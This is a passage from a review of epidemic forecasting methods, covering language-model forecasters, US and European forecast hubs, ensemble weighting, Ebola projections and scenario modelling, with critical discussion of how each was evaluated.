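| Simulated, with a delay before infectiousness | 0.0041 | 0.0111 | 63% |
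| Flu-like illness, south-eastern US | 0.0093 | 0.0209 | 56% |

Su and colleagues tuned EpiNode's decomposition separately for each dataset, while the competing models ran at their default settings, so some of EpiNode's advantage may come from tuning. They also removed or replaced parts of their model to see what each contributed, which Nguyen and colleagues did not do. Splitting the series into three parts gave the lowest error on four of the five datasets, but two parts were better on the simulated epidemic with seasonal rates.

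The flu test uses weekly data from July 2022 to July 2025. The first 70% is used for training, so the forecast covers about 11 months and includes one winter wave. On average, EpiNode predicted the peak in the right week but underestimated its height. Five competing models predicted the peak 28 weeks too late.

Those competitors are a weak benchmark for a seasonal disease, since a forecaster could simply repeat the previous winter. Su and colleagues did not include that baseline, although EpiNode extends its own seasonal component in the same way. Without it, readers cannot tell how much the networks and the SIRS equations improved the forecasts.

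EpiNode did worst in two regions, one that includes Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska and another that includes Oregon and Washington. In both, it underestimated the rapid rise and the height of the peak. Su and colleagues attribute this to irregular waves and abrupt changes in peak size, which were rare in the training data. The successful forecasts are therefore evidence that EpiNode can follow a recurring pattern, but not that it can forecast an epidemic that departs from one.

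Accurate forecasts do not mean that the estimated rates are right. In the simulation with seasonal rates, EpiNode got the direction of change right on 67% of days for β, 51% for γ and 41% for loss of immunity. Guessing between up and down would be right about half the time. The model also produces no uncertainty intervals and does not represent interventions.

### Putting news of a variant into words

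Written reports of a change in transmission often appear before its effects show in the numerical data. For example, laboratories may report that a new variant evades immunity while hospital admissions are still flat. *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PandemicLLM, which uses a large language model to combine such reports with numerical data.

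For each US state and week, PandemicLLM receives a prompt of about 300 words on the state's population and health system, its COVID-19 policies, recent trends and circulating variants. A small network also encodes the recent hospital figures. The model then assigns the coming trend in hospitalisations to one of five classes, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

Du and colleagues trained the model on data from January 2021 to September 2022 and tested it on the next 16 weeks. Depending on its size, the model chose the right class for 55% to 57% of one-week forecasts. A simple rule based on how many states had been in each class at the latest observation was right for 47%. For three-week forecasts, the model was right for 45% to 49% and the rule for 34%.

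During the test, the BQ.1 variant of Omicron spread across the country. A report on its properties appeared on 27 October 2022, and Du and colleagues added the information to the prompts the same week, without retraining the model. In the medium-sized version of the model, variant information reduced a weighted squared error for three-week forecasts by 28%. The information works much like a prior range for a new phase, except that the forecaster supplies it in words. But the test included only one such transition.

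### Replaying the pandemic week by week

In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a longer test to examine how a language-model forecaster recovers after a break. They trained a PandemicLLM-style model on data up to 31 May 2021 and then left its parameters unchanged. They replayed the 81 weeks of the pandemic from 7 June 2021 to 19 December 2022. Each week, the model forecast the hospitalisation trend in all 50 states before receiving any of that week's outcomes.

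The static version of the model learned nothing further, but EpiEvolve keeps a memory of its forecasts and their outcomes, and adds a one-sentence lesson to each. It also turns recurring lessons into rules. For each new forecast, it retrieves eight similar cases and gives half as much weight to those from earlier regimes. A new regime starts when the dominant variant changes or when errors become unusually large. Regimes resemble phases, but a new regime changes which past cases the model relies on rather than the value of β.

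An example from Florida shows how the memory can help. In the week of 13 June 2022, as the BA.5 variant spread, the state's recent trend was mostly stable. Without its memory, the model forecast another stable week. The memory recorded that hospitalisations had risen in Florida as BA.1 arrived, and in neighbouring Georgia the previous week. A rule based on 14 earlier matches also pointed to an increase. With the memory, EpiEvolve correctly forecast a moderate increase.

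The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in each variant period. The recovery lag is the average number of weeks a model took to return to its usual accuracy after a new variant period began.

| Version | Delta | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks | Recovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 58.7 | 71.3 | 64.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 5 weeks |
| Periodic retraining | 58.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 56.6 | 5 weeks |
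| Past cases, no lessons | 60.2 | 71.8 | 66.3 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 59.1 | 4 weeks |
| EpiEvolve | 62.4 | 75.1 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 62.9 | 2 weeks |

EpiEvolve's advantage over the static version was about 4 percentage points in the first three periods and 13 in the last two, when the static version's training data were more than a year old. Tests that removed parts of the system suggest that recognising a new regime helps. Accuracy fell to 61.2% without the detector that starts new regimes, and to 60.4% without the lower weight for cases from other regimes. Recovery took three weeks in both tests.

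Lu and colleagues measured each model's recovery lag as the number of weeks after the change until its accuracy first reached its own average from the fourth week to the end of the period. A model that stays inaccurate can therefore have a short lag, because its average is low. They report that the static version never recovered during the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods, yet its average lag is only five weeks. Chance also affects the lag, which is averaged over just four transitions. With 50 forecasts a week, weekly accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points even if the states are independent.

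The small benefit from periodic retraining is surprising. Du and colleagues' models, trained on data up to September 2022, scored 55% to 57% in the following months, close to EpiEvolve's results for BA.5 and BQ.1. The comparison is rough because the base models differ and the periods overlap only partly, but it suggests that more thorough retraining might have closed much of the gap.

Lu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 32.5% for the US hub's ensemble, which combined forecasts from about forty teams. That figure is a poor measure of the ensemble's quality because the ensemble predicted numbers of hospitalisations, with uncertainty, and Lu and colleagues had to convert each forecast into one of the five trend classes. They sorted its 23 quantiles into the classes and chose the class that held the most. The two extreme classes have no outer limit, so a very uncertain forecast centred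 on no change could count as a substantial rise or fall. In the BA.5 period the converted forecasts were right 13.9% of the time, worse than picking a class at random. Always answering "stable" would have scored 29% over the whole test.

### What a replay does and does not rule out

Replaying an epidemic week by week leaves less room for hindsight than forecasting from a single date. Nguyen and colleagues could choose one starting point and one date for the second phase after seeing the whole wave. Lu and colleagues had to score forecasts from before, during and after every transition, including weeks when the model was bound to forecast poorly. EpiEvolve could learn only from outcomes that preceded each forecast, whereas the Thai policy test by Dudley and colleagues could draw on later episodes. Lu and colleagues did not give the model the boundaries of the five periods, which they used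 only for scoring.

Testing in chronological order does not remove information the language model already has from its training text. EpiEvolve uses Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba released in 2025, more than two years after the test period ended. Its training text probably included accounts of the BA.5 and BQ.1 waves. The static version had the same background information and still did badly in those periods, so the information alone was not enough. But prompts that mention a variant alongside past surges might help the model use it. Researchers could check by disguising the dates and variant names, or by using a model whose training text ended before June 2021.

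Lu and colleagues may also have tuned their settings on the test period. They tried two alternatives for each of three settings: the number of retrieved cases, the interval between rule updates and the threshold for detecting a new regime. The chosen value gave the highest accuracy every time, though this could be because moderate values work well. Any tuning explains only a small part of the result, since even the worst alternative scored 61.2%, well above the static version's 56.1%.

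The replay is realistic only if its inputs match what forecasters had at the time. Each week's outcomes enter EpiEvolve's memory before the next forecast, which leaves almost no time for late reports. In the Florida example, the prompt also gives 6 June 2022 as the date BA.5 emerged, which is the week the BA.5 scoring period begins. The model therefore had the date, although it was not given the scoring boundary itself. Lu and colleagues took the variant information from public surveillance, so a real forecaster might have had it too, if surveillance identified the change that quickly.

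Hindsight can also affect a method's design. EpiEvolve monitors for changes in the dominant variant, and by 2026 researchers knew that new variants had driven the later waves. A designer in May 2021 would have had to guess whether the next change in transmission would come from a variant, a reopening or waning immunity.

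## Forecasts issued in real time

Forecasts recorded before anyone knows the outcome cannot be influenced by hindsight. Forecast hubs have collected millions of them since 2020. In these records, forecasters rarely predicted a turn in case numbers before it appeared in the data, and a model could predict one turn correctly and still be inaccurate overall.

### How a forecast hub works

A hub decides in advance what teams will forecast and in what format. In 2024–25, FluSight, the influenza hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), asked teams to forecast hospital admissions one, two and three weeks ahead, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. Teams could cover 53 places: the whole country, the 50 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. Each forecast had 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with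 a stated probability. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, for example, are the ends of a 95% interval. A complete weekly submission contained 3,657 numbers.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same process at the European COVID-19 hub. Teams had until two days after the week's data were complete to submit their forecasts. Software checked the format, and the organisers published the forecasts and combined them into an ensemble. Once the actual counts arrived, the organisers scored every team by the same rule.

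An ensemble combines the forecasts one quantile at a time. The European hub first used the mean, but a single extreme submission could make the intervals enormous, so the hub switched to the median in July 2021. If five teams put their 97.5% quantiles at 140, 150, 160, 180 and 5,000 cases, the mean is 1,126 and the median is 160. The median has a drawback near a change point, because it discounts a small minority of models even when they are right.

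A forecast hub is the hardest test of whether anyone can predict a change in transmission, because teams can't choose when to forecast. They submit forecasts every week without knowing whether a change is about to begin, and the most recent data are still incomplete because some reports arrive late. A team that keeps predicting a change will score badly in the weeks when none comes.

Scenario hubs collect projections under stated assumptions, whereas the US COVID-19 hub asked for forecasts that allowed for any change in policy, behaviour or the virus. But only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change.

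### US case forecasts, 2020–2021

The 9.7 million forecasts in that evaluation were issued between late July 2020 and late December 2021, for one to four weeks ahead. About 97% of them are for counties, and epidemics in neighbouring counties usually grow and shrink together. The forecasts also cover only 17 months and a few waves, so they provide far fewer than 9.7 million independent tests.

Only seven of 22 teams had a better relative WIS than the last-value baseline for states and territories, while 11 did nationally. Six models beat the baseline at both levels, including the hub's ensemble and the Los Alamos growth-rate model, whose forecasts of British cases had been about as accurate as Cardt's. CU-select did too, but the other two models that assumed changing behaviour did not. Three models are too few to show whether that assumption helped.

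Nearly all the teams were overconfident. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographical level, and the lowest coverage was 23%. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level. Relative to the baseline, most models also did worse in small counties than in large ones, probably because chance affects small numbers more.

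To find out when the forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues used estimates of R to sort each state's weeks into four stages of a wave. They call these stages epidemic phases, which are different from the phases of a model. They classed a week as increasing if R had a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decreasing if R had a 90% probability of being below 1. They classed the weeks between a rise and a fall as a peak, and those between a fall and a rise as a trough.

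| Stage | Common errors | Scores of most teams |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Too few cases | Worst |
| Peak | Further growth predicted, though most teams still forecast too few cases | Better than the baseline's average |
| Decreasing | Too many cases | Second worst |
| Trough | Further decline predicted | Better than the baseline's average, with the best coverage |

The scores adjust for the number of cases and use the baseline's average over all four stages as the reference. They therefore show which stages were hardest to forecast, but not whether a team beat the baseline within a stage.

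These errors resemble those of a model that keeps using an old growth rate. Teams were more likely to predict an increase for peak weeks than for weeks when cases were still climbing. Most forecasts had 50% intervals that included the latest count, so they gave no clear direction. In the winter, Delta and Omicron waves, the ensemble and other models often predicted possible or probable changes, but the actual changes were faster.

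In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as cases grew in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC had posted the case forecasts on its website since August 2020 but stopped in December 2021 because of these repeated failures. The last set it posted had the worst WIS of the whole period, and in most places the reported counts fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon.

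The ensemble nevertheless beat the baseline in all four stages and was one of the best case forecasts available, but it was still too unreliable to publish. LNQ-ens1 did better on most measures, but its submissions ended in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Lopez and colleagues point out that most teams' death forecasts did beat the baseline, which repeats the last observed value. Between April 2020 and October 2021, 18 of the 27 models in the US hub's record of death forecasts had a better relative WIS than the baseline. The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, and its 50% and 95% intervals contained close to 50% and 95% of outcomes.

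Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow reported cases by weeks. Suppose that 1% of reported cases die, exactly three weeks after the report, and that the latest three weekly case counts are 20,000, 26,000 and 22,000. Deaths over the next three weeks should be 200, 260 and 220. The forecaster can predict this peak without predicting transmission, because cases have already peaked, but a forecast for the fourth week would need next week's cases.

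*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022) distinguishes forecasting deaths, for which cases are a leading indicator, from forecasting cases, which requires projecting the epidemic itself. Without a leading indicator, case forecasters largely extend the current trend, unless they carefully account for changing restrictions. A change in transmission takes time to appear in reported cases, so case forecasters can miss it at first, while death forecasters can see its effects in case counts before deaths change.

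Sherratt and colleagues found the same contrast in 32 European countries between March 2021 and March 2022. The ensemble's case forecasts got worse at longer horizons, while the performance of its death forecasts was stable up to four weeks ahead. They advise relying more on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' case forecasts and 91% of their death forecasts, but these percentages only compare models with one another and do not measure the ensemble's accuracy.

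Death forecasts still went wrong when trends changed quickly. American models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The share of reported cases that end in death can also change. If vaccination halves it, a model that keeps the old share will forecast twice as many deaths as occur. Deaths are also less useful as a warning, because by the time they rise, infections have been rising for weeks.

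### A pre-registered test in Germany and Poland

The organisers of the German and Polish hub registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, before the study's forecasts began, so they could not choose a favourable scoring rule or horizon afterwards. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers the first ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December 2020, when both countries were tightening restrictions. Most models did not reliably beat the last-value baseline for cases.

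Restrictions were fairly stable in the second period, from January to April 2021, and most models did beat the baseline. The organisers also tested a simple extrapolation. If cases or deaths had moved in one direction for three weeks, it extended the latest weekly growth rate; otherwise it predicted no change. The table shows the WIS of two-week forecasts in that period, divided by the WIS of the last-value baseline.

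| Target | Simple extrapolation | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Cases, Poland | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Deaths, Poland | 1.03 | 0.50 |

For deaths, the ensemble's error was less than half that of the extrapolation. For cases, its error was only 13% lower in Germany and 27% lower in Poland. These results are based on 12 weekly forecasts per target.

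The right baseline depends on the period. German cases were on a plateau in November and early December 2020, so a forecast that repeated the last observed value was hard to beat, but it was easy to beat during the long rises and falls of early 2021. Over both periods together, the ensemble did not beat this baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. The ensemble's 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland.

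### The upturn most models missed

German cases began to rise again in late February 2021 as the Alpha variant replaced older strains. Forecasters knew from Britain and Denmark that this might happen, but they had little representative sequencing data for predicting when.

A new variant can make a shrinking epidemic grow again even if neither strain's growth rate changes. Suppose that 700 of this week's 1,000 cases come from an old strain that shrinks by 20% a week, and 300 from a variant that grows by 30% a week. Total cases fell by about 10% over the past week. If that decline continued, there would be 669 weekly cases in four weeks, but the two strains together will produce 1,144. A forecaster who sees only the total will find an apparent change point, but one who also knows the variant's share and growth rate can predict the upturn with constant parameters for each strain.

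Most of the German hub's models responded to the Alpha variant only after total cases had started rising again. Two teams added a second variant to their models on 1 March, and the forecasts from one of these models, Karlen-pypm, went from the most optimistic in the hub to the most pessimistic.

Only one model, ITWW-county_repro, predicted an upturn on 15 February. It extends recent trends county by county and adds up the results, so it may have detected early growth in a few states. But it had also predicted upturns earlier in the decline, when none followed. Over the 12 weeks, the WIS of its two-week forecasts of German cases was about 50% worse than the last-value baseline's, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome only twice.

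This record shows that judging models only at turning points can be misleading. Suppose weekly cases are 100 in 19 weeks out of 20 and 200 in the other. Someone who always forecasts 200 is exactly right in the unusual week but has an average error of 95 over the whole period, compared with 5 for someone who always forecasts 100 and misses the jump.

### The Polish peak

Two Polish teams did predict a turning point without repeated false alarms. Poland's third wave peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021. Most models, and therefore the median ensemble, predicted that cases would keep rising, but MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel predicted the decline. Both are agent-based models, which simulate individual people and their contacts. The teams later said they had expected tighter restrictions, which Poland introduced on 27 March, and possibly a seasonal drop in transmission. Both teams drew heavily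 on the effects of earlier Polish restrictions.

In effect, the forecasters gave a new phase a prior based on past measures, as Dehning and colleagues suggested for Germany. Over the whole period, MOCOS-agent1's two-week case forecasts had a WIS half that of the last-value baseline and 30% lower than the ensemble's, an advantage that came largely from this one turning point.

However, the new restrictions may not have caused the peak. Dehning and colleagues estimated a delay of about 11 days between infection and report in Germany. With a similar delay in Poland, measures introduced on 27 March would hardly have affected the cases reported by 3 April. Seasonal effects or earlier changes in behaviour may have contributed to the peak, and the Easter weekend made the counts less reliable. The two teams predicted the turn correctly, but one peak is too little evidence to tell whether their estimate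 of the restrictions' effect was right.

### Newer hub results

Hubs now also collect forecasts of other respiratory illnesses. RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, covers flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025). In the United States, FluSight has collected forecasts of hospital admissions for several winters. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second.

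*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored the median ensemble that FluSight used over three seasons. The table shows the ensemble's national results.

| Season | Ensemble WIS divided by baseline WIS | 95% coverage, ensemble | 95% coverage, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.70 | 81% | 64% |
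| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 91% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | 0.56 | 92% | 71% |

The ensemble's advantage over the baseline was largest in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes. WIS rose by more than half from the previous season for the ensemble, but doubled for the baseline. In 2022–23, influenza came early and the evaluation missed much of the period before the peak, so the low coverage that season does not mainly reflect a failure to predict the rise.

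These results are better than the US hub's for COVID-19 cases, but the tasks differ. Influenza forecasters have earlier winters to learn from, and hospital admissions depend less on how many people get tested than case counts do.

Frutos and colleagues also gave more weight to models that had done well in the previous two, four or six weeks. They computed these weighted ensembles afterwards, so only the unweighted results are a real-time record. A two-week weighted mean had a national WIS 20% lower than the unweighted median's in 2024–25, but more than twice as high as the unweighted median's in 2022–23. A six-week weighted median was 9% better in 2023–24 and 8% worse the next year. They suggest that short windows may suit changeable seasons, but a forecaster choosing a window in October doesn't yet know whether the season will be changeable.

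*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that forecasting programs written by AI, also tested retrospectively, had an average WIS of 26 for COVID-19 hospitalisations, compared with 29 for the US hub's ensemble.

### An ensemble that learns from earlier surges

In *Phase-Informed Bayesian Ensemble Models Improve Performance of COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023), Adiga, Kaur and colleagues tried to use phases to improve an ensemble that was already running in the US hub. The ensemble combined six models, including simple autoregressions, a neural network and an SEIR model, and weighted them by accuracy in recent weeks.

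The ensemble's weights adjusted too slowly. The SEIR model typically captured the rapid rise at the start of a surge but overestimated growth in the following weeks. By then, its recent accuracy had given it a high weight, so it made the ensemble's forecasts too high.

The new version fits a chain of straight lines to each series of weekly cases. It labels a segment a surge if cases rise by at least 10% from start to end, a decline if they fall by at least 10%, and a plateau otherwise. It then calculates the models' weights from all earlier weeks with the same label as the current one. If a new surge follows a long plateau, for example, the ensemble can weight models by how well they performed in the previous surge rather than on the plateau. These phases can recur, and they change the models' weights but do not give β a new value.

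Adiga and colleagues compared the two versions on county forecasts from August 2020 to January 2022. The phase-informed version's typical error was slightly smaller than the original's or about the same, and over the whole period both ranked around sixth or seventh among the hub's models. The phase-informed version did better in surges. For forecasts four weeks ahead, its median rank was fourth of nine models in the Delta surge and first of six in the Omicron surge. (The abstract gives third place for Delta.)

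Only the original version issued forecasts in real time. Adiga and colleagues designed the phase-informed version in response to failures they had already seen, and ran it afterwards. They chose the two surges because most models had done badly in them. Each surge window lasted one month, so it contained only about five weekly forecasts. Ranks also do not show how large the errors were. The method has to recognise a surge before it can change the weights, so at best it shortens the delay in adjusting to a break.

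### Different models for different stages of an Ebola outbreak

In *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic*, Roosa, Tariq and colleagues (2020) tested whether forecasters should change models as an outbreak develops. They made 29 weekly forecasts for the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 11 March and 23 September 2019, with horizons of one to four weeks.

None of the seven approaches compared represents infection or recovery directly. The simplest is a logistic curve, in which new cases rise and fall symmetrically. The Richards model lets the fall differ from the rise, and its "endemic" extension lets cases settle at a steady level. A double logistic curve allows two peaks, or a steady period followed by a decline. Two other models build the outbreak from overlapping smaller waves.

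The remaining approach works through the first four models in order of complexity. It switches to the next model when that model's 95% intervals contain more of the past data, and it never switches back. The switches divided the outbreak into four stages. The table gives the mean absolute error of the four-week forecasts, in cases per week. The bottom row is the average across stages, weighted by the number of forecasts in each.

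| Stage | Forecasts | Switching approach | Richards throughout | Endemic Richards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 4 | 37.5 (logistic) | 36.1 | 18.6 |
| Early fluctuation | 10 | 33.9 (Richards) | 33.9 | 51.1 |
| Later fluctuation | 6 | 8.7 (endemic Richards) | 31.7 | 8.7 |
| Decline | 9 | 13.2 (double logistic) | 11.9 | 36.1 |
| All | 29 | 22.8 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

No single model did well throughout. The endemic Richards model did very well while cases held steady, but its error quadrupled when cases declined, and its 95% intervals then contained only 17% of outcomes. Switching between models gave an average error 15% lower than using the Richards model throughout. All of that gain came from the six forecasts in the later fluctuation, when the Richards model's 95% intervals contained none of the outcomes.

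How well a model fitted past data was a poor guide to which model to choose. Models with overlapping waves often fitted best, but during the decline they predicted new upturns that did not occur. Roosa and colleagues also found that accuracy in one stage did not clearly predict accuracy in the next, a problem that also affects FluSight's weighted ensembles.

The data in this test were close to what a forecaster would have had at the time. Roosa and colleagues used successive World Health Organization reports, corrected each one for late reporting and left out the newest, least reliable week. But they published the comparison in August 2020, after the period was over, so hindsight could have influenced their choice of models and switching rule. They also didn't compare the models with a baseline that repeats the last observed value, which might have done well while cases held steady.

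Most importantly, the test begins after the largest break. Cases surged in February 2019 as armed groups attacked treatment centres and trust in the response fell. Several groups' earlier forecasts had missed this surge. Roosa and colleagues started every fit on 11 February, which in effect set a change point by hand, and they acknowledge that none of their seven approaches would have predicted the surge.

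### Why hub records cannot isolate the effect of phases

Hub teams differ in many ways at once. The Polish teams that predicted the peak used agent-based models, had local knowledge, made some allowance for Alpha and expected new restrictions. Any of these could have helped. The LNQ-ens1 team weighted its component models by hand each week, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from that weighting, from a particular component or from its data.

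A team can also change its method while keeping the same name. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model called Influpaint that ranked 24th of 27 by WIS in FluSight's 2023–24 season. After its developers refined its training data and algorithms, it was among the top models in 2024–25. Averaging such a team's scores over several seasons would combine the results of different methods.

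Statistical comparisons across teams cannot fully correct for these differences. Rahmandad and colleagues looked for features that accurate death models shared, but had to build their own test model to measure the contribution of behavioural feedback. Lopez and colleagues recommend the same kind of experiment, in which researchers remove one feature at a time and rerun the forecasts on stable past data. This isolates each feature's effect, but researchers' knowledge of what happened later could again influence the results.

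A hub could avoid both problems if teams submitted two versions of the same model each week, one with phases and one without, using the same data and deadline. Teams would also have to record their rule for starting a new phase and setting its prior range, so that they could not change it after a break. The comparison would still need to cover many breaks, because a few large waves could otherwise determine the result.

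## Scenario projections and how they fared

The two Polish teams that predicted the peak of spring 2021 had to guess what their government would do. A scenario projection avoids that guess by estimating what would happen under each possible decision. This makes most sense when the readers will make the decision themselves, because a health minister considering a lockdown has little use for an estimate of how likely they are to order one.

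Modellers also use scenarios for other unknowns, such as how many people will accept a new vaccine. But most of the scenarios never happen, so it is hard to tell afterwards how good the model was.

### The 2014 Ebola projection

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases of Ebola, and the total was doubling about every 20 days. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected what would happen with and without a larger response. Their spreadsheet model, built at the CDC, sorts patients into three groups: those in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, those at home or in the community with precautions that reduce transmission, and those at home with no effective isolation. The scenarios differ in how many patients are in each group.

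The model projected about 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. The team also compared the model's prediction of hospital beds in use with experts' estimates and concluded that true cases might be 2.5 times the reported ones, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

In the main intervention scenario, the share of patients in treatment units or under effective precautions rises from 18% in late August to 70% in late December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. Another scenario raises the share in treatment units from 10% to 70% in monthly steps. This is a multi-phase model in which the modellers chose the phases instead of estimating them. They ran it with three starting dates to measure the effect of delay.

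| Start of the increase | Most cases in a day, up to 20 January |
|---|---|
| 23 September | 1,335 |
| 23 October | 4,178 |
| 22 November | 10,184 |

The first month of delay triples the peak. This follows almost directly from the growth rate, because cases in the no-change projection double every 18 days from October onwards and so triple in a month. In the last row, cases may still be rising when the model stops.

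About 21,000 cases had occurred by mid-January, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *CDC’s top disease modeler courts controversy* (2015). The final count was 24,802 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths when Guinea is included, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016).

### How far the criticism is fair

The Salt Lake Tribune compared the projection of 1.4 million cases, which includes unreported cases, with a count of reported ones, and put the projection at 65 times the actual number. The projection of 550,000, which was not corrected for underreporting, was about 26 times too high.

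Even that figure wrongly treats the projection as a forecast. According to the CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015), the earlier estimates showed what could happen if nobody acted to slow the spread. Aid was already on its way when the projection came out, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the higher numbers would become "very unlikely" as the response grew. In November 2014, the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, said the agency no longer expected those numbers to come true (Stobbe 2014, *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*).

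A stronger criticism is that the projection ran for 145 days beyond the last data, although the team had checked the model against reports only 11 to 16 days ahead, where it was within 9%. The team itself suggested, in its list of limitations, that three months might have been more appropriate. At the implied growth rate, stopping there would have given about 75,000 cases instead of 550,000. The World Health Organization stopped its projection in early November, at 21,000 cases in three countries.

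The no-change scenario also combined the assumptions that no more help would arrive and that people would not change their behaviour. Donors needed to know what would happen without more help, but even then people might have avoided the sick and buried the dead more safely. In the 1995 Ebola outbreak, R fell below 1 before control measures began. A Virginia Tech modelling team had likewise left out changes in behaviour and health care. It first projected several hundred thousand infections in Liberia, then lowered its estimate to below 100,000 as behaviour changed, according to Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*. Chretien reviewed 66 modelling studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, and most of the forecasts were far too high.

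The range from 550,000 to 1.4 million reflects only uncertainty about unreported cases, not uncertainty about the growth rate, which matters far more over five months. If cases had doubled every 25 days after September instead of every 18, the lower figure would have been about 180,000.

### When a projection changes the outcome

The Ebola projection was meant to prompt action, and it probably did. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a review of the agency's own work, that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid based partly on the projection. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion.

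A projection can turn out too high because the warning led to effective action or because the epidemic would have faded anyway, and the final case count does not show which. The review cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. If those cases had kept doubling every 20 days, they would have grown to about 150,000 by 20 January, well short of the gap between the projection and the outcome. The estimate also assumes how the epidemic would have grown without the measures, so it is not independent evidence for the no-change scenario.

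### Four futures from two uncertain factors

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, made such projections routine. Its organisers choose two uncertain factors, set two levels for each, and combine them into four scenarios. One round in 2021, for example, combined high and low vaccination coverage with high and low transmissibility of the Delta variant. Several teams project cases, hospitalisations and deaths under all four scenarios three months to a year ahead. A European hub adopted the same design in 2022, as *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes.

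Crossing the factors shows the effect of changing one while the other stays the same. The Hub's 19th round, for April 2025 to April 2026, crossed who should get a COVID-19 vaccine with when vaccination should start, and added a scenario with no vaccination. Nande, Larsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* that vaccinating high-risk people from mid-August would prevent 90,000 hospitalisations. Including everyone eligible would prevent another 26,000. Also moving the start to late June would prevent 15,000 more, but the 95% interval for that figure runs from −3,000 to 33,000.

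Unlike most forecast hubs, the Hub combines its models by averaging their probabilities rather than the ends of their intervals. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 90 to 110 and another's is 190 to 210. Averaging the ends gives 140 to 160, a range to which both models assign very low probability. Averaging the probabilities gives an interval from about 90 to 210, which reflects the disagreement between them. Since its fourth round, the Hub has also left out the most extreme values.

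### What happened to the Hub's scenarios

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated the 14 rounds that the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. The real value fell between the two scenario levels for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They could not check some assumptions, such as those about masks and distancing, because no data matched them closely enough. The result also depends on how far apart the organisers set the two levels, since a wider range is more likely to contain the real value.

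New variants caused scenarios to diverge from reality more than wrong assumptions about vaccination did. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant before the projection ended. Howerton and colleagues report that scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average. That average probably includes rounds that no variant interrupted, because five of the interrupted rounds had only 13 to 22 usable weeks. Omicron arrived so quickly that the Hub cancelled one round before releasing it. The last four rounds counted as valid throughout because they included hypothetical new variants, but no data were available to check their assumptions about those variants.

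The evaluators scored the projections after excluding the weeks when an unforeseen variant had taken over. They used the scenario closest to what happened, or two scenarios when they could not choose between them. The table gives the combined projections' results for the remaining weeks.

| | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS divided by the last-value baseline's | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
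| WIS divided by that of four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| 95% coverage, combined projection | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| 95% coverage, typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The projections clearly beat the baseline, although that baseline is easy to beat over several months. They did worse than the US forecast hub's four-week forecasts, which usually had newer data. However, the projections had an advantage the forecasts did not, because the evaluators chose the best-matching scenario afterwards. Coverage was 79%, well below the 95% target, though the paper's abstract describes it as near the target.

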